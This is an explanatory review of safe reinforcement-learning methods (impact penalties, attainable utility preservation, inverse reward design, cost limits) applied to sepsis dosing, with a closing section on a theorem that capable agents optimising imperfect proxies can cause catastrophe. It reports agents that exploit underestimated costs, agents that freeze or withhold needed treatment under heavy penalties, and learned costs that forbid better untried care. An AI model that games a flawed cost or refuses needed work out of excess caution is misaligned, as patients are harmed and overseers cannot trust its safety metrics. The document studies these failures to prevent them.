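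Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline performed well in all three main test environments. However, the researchers chose the penalty weight β using a performance score that the agent never receives, so the results show how the penalty performs when it is well tuned. The exact calculation also covers every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny environments.

The stepwise baseline can fail to penalize harm when doing nothing would be worse, which matters in medicine. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. For a patient in septic shock, doing nothing may mean death, and a treatment that needlessly damages the kidneys still leaves more states reachable than death does. Usual care would be a better baseline, but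 someone would have to define it.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces reachable states with goals. The agent receives

r(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The N auxiliary rewards can be arbitrary, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest return the agent could earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. A robot that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at many possible tasks. An agent that preserves its ability to do many tasks may therefore preserve what the designer cares about, even though nobody specified it.

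*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested one such measure, AUP, in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent is rewarded for creating or removing certain cells. Its side-effect score depends on how much it disturbs green cells, which the reward ignores. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward, a one-number summary of the screen that a neural network learned from random exploration.

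The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard algorithm, trained on the game's reward alone:

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, with more green cells around | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells, while others appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

The AUP penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, and in two of them the agent also earned more reward. It hurt performance most in the task with more green cells to avoid, where episodes lasted about 780 steps instead of 472 and the agent still earned less reward. A simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks, but it reduced reward, and when other cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned none.

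It is less clear why AUP succeeded. If protection came from covering many possible goals, more auxiliary rewards should help, but Turner and colleagues found that using four or eight worked poorly. In the main comparison, they also tested the agents on the same layouts used for training.

AUP only lightly penalizes harm that the agent can undo. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other within five steps. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, the best returns from the two states can differ by at most 4.7, out of a possible 33.3. A treatment that causes severe but temporary pain could therefore incur only a small penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related criticism that AUP protects the agent's own options. A patient's interests may depend on things that don't affect what the agent can do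 next.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the situations the designer had in mind. In its example, a designer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover. Her reward is good evidence of what she wants on dirt and grass, but almost no evidence about lava.

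Their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, where φ might count the steps on each type of terrain. The robot works out the average features φ̃ that result from maximising the written reward in the training environment. The probability of the true weights being w is then proportional to

prior(w) × exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make any behaviour look good. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the written reward gives no evidence for one lava weight over another.

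A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still cross it. Suppose a route of 4 steps crosses one cell of lava, a route of 8 steps avoids it, and each step subtracts 1 point. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, its average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route, for −4 instead of −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. The short route then scores −14, so the robot takes the long one.

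This caution makes the robot take four extra steps when the new terrain is harmless. If the new terrain is a pot of gold worth 10 points, the robot still goes around it and scores 14 points less than it would have on the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while each test map was 5% lava. The robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. The problem was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that had never been trained on lava, because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target.

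Worst-case planning also needs a reference point to compare each plan with. If that point is the robot's starting position, which then has a value of zero under every candidate reward, the robot tends to stay there whenever it is very uncertain. Typical behaviour in training worked best as the reference point.

The method is limited to small environments because inferring the true reward requires solving planning problems. It also assumes that the written reward is approximately right for the training environment, as does *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method therefore doesn't prevent side effects of a reward that was already wrong in that environment.

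That assumption is a problem for lactate. Patients with high lactate were already in the hospital records when researchers chose the SOFA reward. If an agent that maximises this reward lets lactate rise, the method would treat that as evidence that high lactate is acceptable. The method is better suited to a drug or a type of patient that the records don't include.

### Moving to where the cost is wrong

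Even a penalty for the right harm can measure it imperfectly, and training then favours policies that visit states where the penalty understates the harm.

The underestimate grows with the number of options. In the earlier example, the true cost was 10, each noisy estimate was either 8 or 12, and the lower of two estimates averaged 9. The lowest of ten averages 8.004, so the agent underestimates the cost by about 2 even though each estimate is right on average.

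A tighter limit doesn't fix a cost that misses some kinds of danger. Suppose a hospital allows two dangerous windows per stay, and a policy increases its reward through a kind of danger that the cost doesn't count. If the patient spends three windows in that danger, the measured cost doesn't change. The policy can still use its full allowance of two, so the patient can be in danger for five windows. Raising the multiplier doesn't help either, because the three uncounted windows have a cost of zero.

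The hacked proxies that Laidlaw and colleagues tested had no separate cost, but an agent trained with a penalty maximises r − λc, so an error in the cost c affects training in the same way as an error in the reward r. The underestimated costs in Gao and colleagues' tests and the decline that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw with longer training, both from 2025, are consistent with this. None of these studies tested it directly by planting a known error in a cost and measuring how quickly the policy exploits it.

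One remedy is to keep correcting the cost as the policy changes. Chirra and colleagues gather feedback on episodes with enough new states, where they expect the cost to be least reliable, and retrain it after each round.

An evaluator who misjudges a familiar state may never be asked about it again. The program also counts new states rather than new combinations of state and action, because counting combinations made the results worse. An unusual dose given to a patient in a familiar state would therefore not count as new. Hospitals also can't run the latest policy on patients just to find out where the cost is wrong.

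### Repeating the experts' mistakes

A penalty learned from experts can miss dangers that the experts missed. Suppose every clinician in the records gives a drug that later research shows to be harmful. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm cannot forbid the drug, because it never rules out anything an expert did.

The same method can forbid a better treatment that no clinician had thought of. If ten clinicians all choose a plan with a return of 1 because they don't know about a plan with a return of 5, the model makes their choices about 280,000 trillion times more likely if the better plan is forbidden than if it is allowed. For the earlier fast plan, which had a return of 3, the ratio was 1.7 billion. The more an untried treatment would improve the reward, the more strongly the algorithm rates it as unsafe. This happens because the model assumes that experts know all their options, so it treats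 a plan they never considered as one they deliberately avoided.

Designers can combine the learned cost with stated clinical limits. If a trial has shown that a drug is harmful, they can write a cost that rules it out regardless of what the records contain. Keeping this cost separate from the learned one also lets clinicians check which cost ruled out a treatment.

But an extra limit can only reduce the set of permitted policies. It can ban the harmful drug, but someone has to relax the learned cost to permit the better treatment, ideally after a trial. Fang and colleagues' policy gives uniformly low vasopressor doses, so a written maximum dose would do nothing for a patient who needs more. A written minimum blood pressure might conflict with the learned cost, and that conflict would at least alert clinicians to the problem.

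### Harm that an average conceals

A limit on average harm can allow a policy to keep one patient in danger throughout treatment or to concentrate harm in one group. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and limits serious harm to 5% of them. A policy that seriously harms 10 of 900 robust patients and 40 of 100 frail ones meets the limit exactly. The risk is 1.1% for a robust patient and 40% for a frail one.

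Better average outcomes can also hide harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of surgery, which may cause complications in early-stage patients who would have had a better quality of life with a less invasive treatment. The paper therefore subtracts β times a *harm rate* from the expected outcome. The harm rate compares the chosen action with a reference action.

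The harm rate is hard to measure because no patient receives both treatments. If 80% of patients survive with surgery and 70% with a drug, surgery might save 10% of patients and harm nobody. It might also save 30% and kill 20% who would have survived on the drug. The survival figures are the same in both cases, so estimating the harm rate requires further assumptions or information that distinguishes the patients.

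A separate 5% limit for each group would allow the hospital to harm at most five of the 100 frail patients. A limit on every state or on the worst outcomes can protect patients whose group nobody has identified. These stricter limits can greatly reduce the reward. In the dosing example with two indistinguishable types of patient, removing all risk to the vulnerable ones meant withholding the high dose from everyone.

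Separate limits for each group also require more data. To be 95% confident that a harm affects fewer than 1% of a group, a hospital needs to observe 299 patients from that group with no cases of the harm. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, the hospital needs about 6,000 patients in total, close to the size of Fang and colleagues' entire validation set. A tail limit doesn't require group labels, but it depends on the cost being accurate in the rare, severe cases where data are scarcest.

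### When the penalty favours doing nothing

If a penalty is made heavier and heavier, the agent eventually stops doing its job. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues normally raised the penalty coefficient to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving.

An agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned the task can avoid the penalty by doing nothing and never learn how to earn the reward safely. Turner and colleagues therefore started the penalty coefficient at 0.001 and raised it gradually.

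Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original AUP gives no principled way to choose the coefficient and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their method adjusts the coefficient during use, raising it after harm and lowering it after safe actions. They prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target, because a large enough coefficient always makes the agent choose a conservative baseline action.

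The guarantee holds only if the baseline is safe enough. In sepsis, giving no vasopressor can be fatal. If withholding it were the baseline, each death would raise the penalty coefficient, so the agent would withhold treatment more often and more patients would die.

Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose a patient in deep shock has low blood pressure in every time window without a full dose of vasopressor. The hospital allows low pressure in at most 30% of windows and a full dose in at most 50%. The patient needs a full dose in at least 70% of windows to meet the pressure limit, so no policy can meet both limits.

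When the limits contradict each other, a Lagrangian method keeps running without reporting it. With one multiplier per limit and equal step sizes, it alternates between giving the dose and withholding it. Over a long training run, it gives the dose 60% of the time on average, which breaks each limit by ten percentage points. Both multipliers keep growing, and the reward doesn't affect the long-run split.

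The choice of units affects the result. Doubling the scale of the drug cost and its limit leaves the clinical requirement unchanged, but the average falls to 54%. The algorithm has set a trade-off between low pressure and drug exposure that no clinician considered. Before training, a designer should therefore check whether the limits are compatible, decide which one may be relaxed, and arrange for patients who can't meet them to be referred to a clinician. Multipliers that keep rising during training are a warning that the limits may be incompatible.

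### Mistaking a low cost for safety

After training, a low penalty is weak evidence that a policy is safe, because training selected the policy for its low penalty. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If training leads 90% of unsafe policies to have a low penalty, and safe policies always have one, then seeing a low penalty reduces that chance only to 18%. If all safe policies but only 30% of unsafe ones passed a separate test that training never used, passing it would reduce the chance to 7%.

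SafeLife's side-effect score is an independent measure because the agent never trains on it. For sepsis, researchers could reserve a measure such as new kidney injury for the final check, but it would gradually lose its independence if they started using it to choose policies. Turner and colleagues warn developers against relying blindly on a side-effect penalty, even a well-tested one.

### Why greater capability can make an imperfect objective worse

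A test on today's agent may be a poor guide to how a more capable one trained on the same objective would behave. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a result about the extreme case, an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is *consequentialist*, meaning it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

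They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V between two benchmarks. The first is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The second is the expected true reward when a perfectly informed agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot, for example, might rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people.

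Their first theorem states that to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here q is the expected true reward from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. To find p, take the highest probability with which an informed agent could bring about a particular outcome, average it over possible environments, and use the largest such average.

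The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to provide alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs roughly a million of them.

The theorem doesn't by itself show that the requirement is impractical. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might require far more, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying *a* safe outcome takes that much information only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, about seven bits would be enough.

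The proof also relies on strong assumptions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones.
- Which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and doesn't revise it.

A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by grouping outcomes, so that the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Real generalisation probably lies between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. They acknowledge that a system isn't explicitly optimising such an objective if its training stopped early and it no longer learns in use.

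The paper doesn't analyse a separate cost, but its assumptions largely determine whether adding one would help. If the reward r and the cost c both depend only on the outcome, and the coefficient λ is fixed, then r − λc is also a consequentialist proxy and the theorem applies to it unchanged. The cost helps only by adding information about the true objective.

A cost limit is different because the multiplier that enforces it depends on the environment. But the argument still applies to a limit on outcomes in the paper's simplest example, where each policy leads to one certain outcome. The proof there requires only that the agent's choice among attainable outcomes depends on what the designer specified, which can include a cost and a limit as well as a reward.

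Restricting the agent's actions can help even when the reward omits relevant variables. For example, a designer can set a maximum dose that applies whatever the predicted benefit, or penalise departures from clinicians' usual choices. Marklund and colleagues showed that weakly optimising a poor proxy can be useful, which supports such restrictions. Their result doesn't show how strict the restrictions should be, and they can also prevent the agent from discovering a better treatment.

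The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, so it also doesn't cover a cost that people keep revising. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective through feedback on the agent's behaviour, questions the agent asks, and what it can learn about people's wishes from the environment. They leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

A sepsis agent that controls only two doses is far from this extreme, so errors in the cost function and conflicts between limits are more immediate dangers. The theorem matters more if a hospital gives a similar objective to a system that can also order tests, rewrite records and decide which patients to admit.
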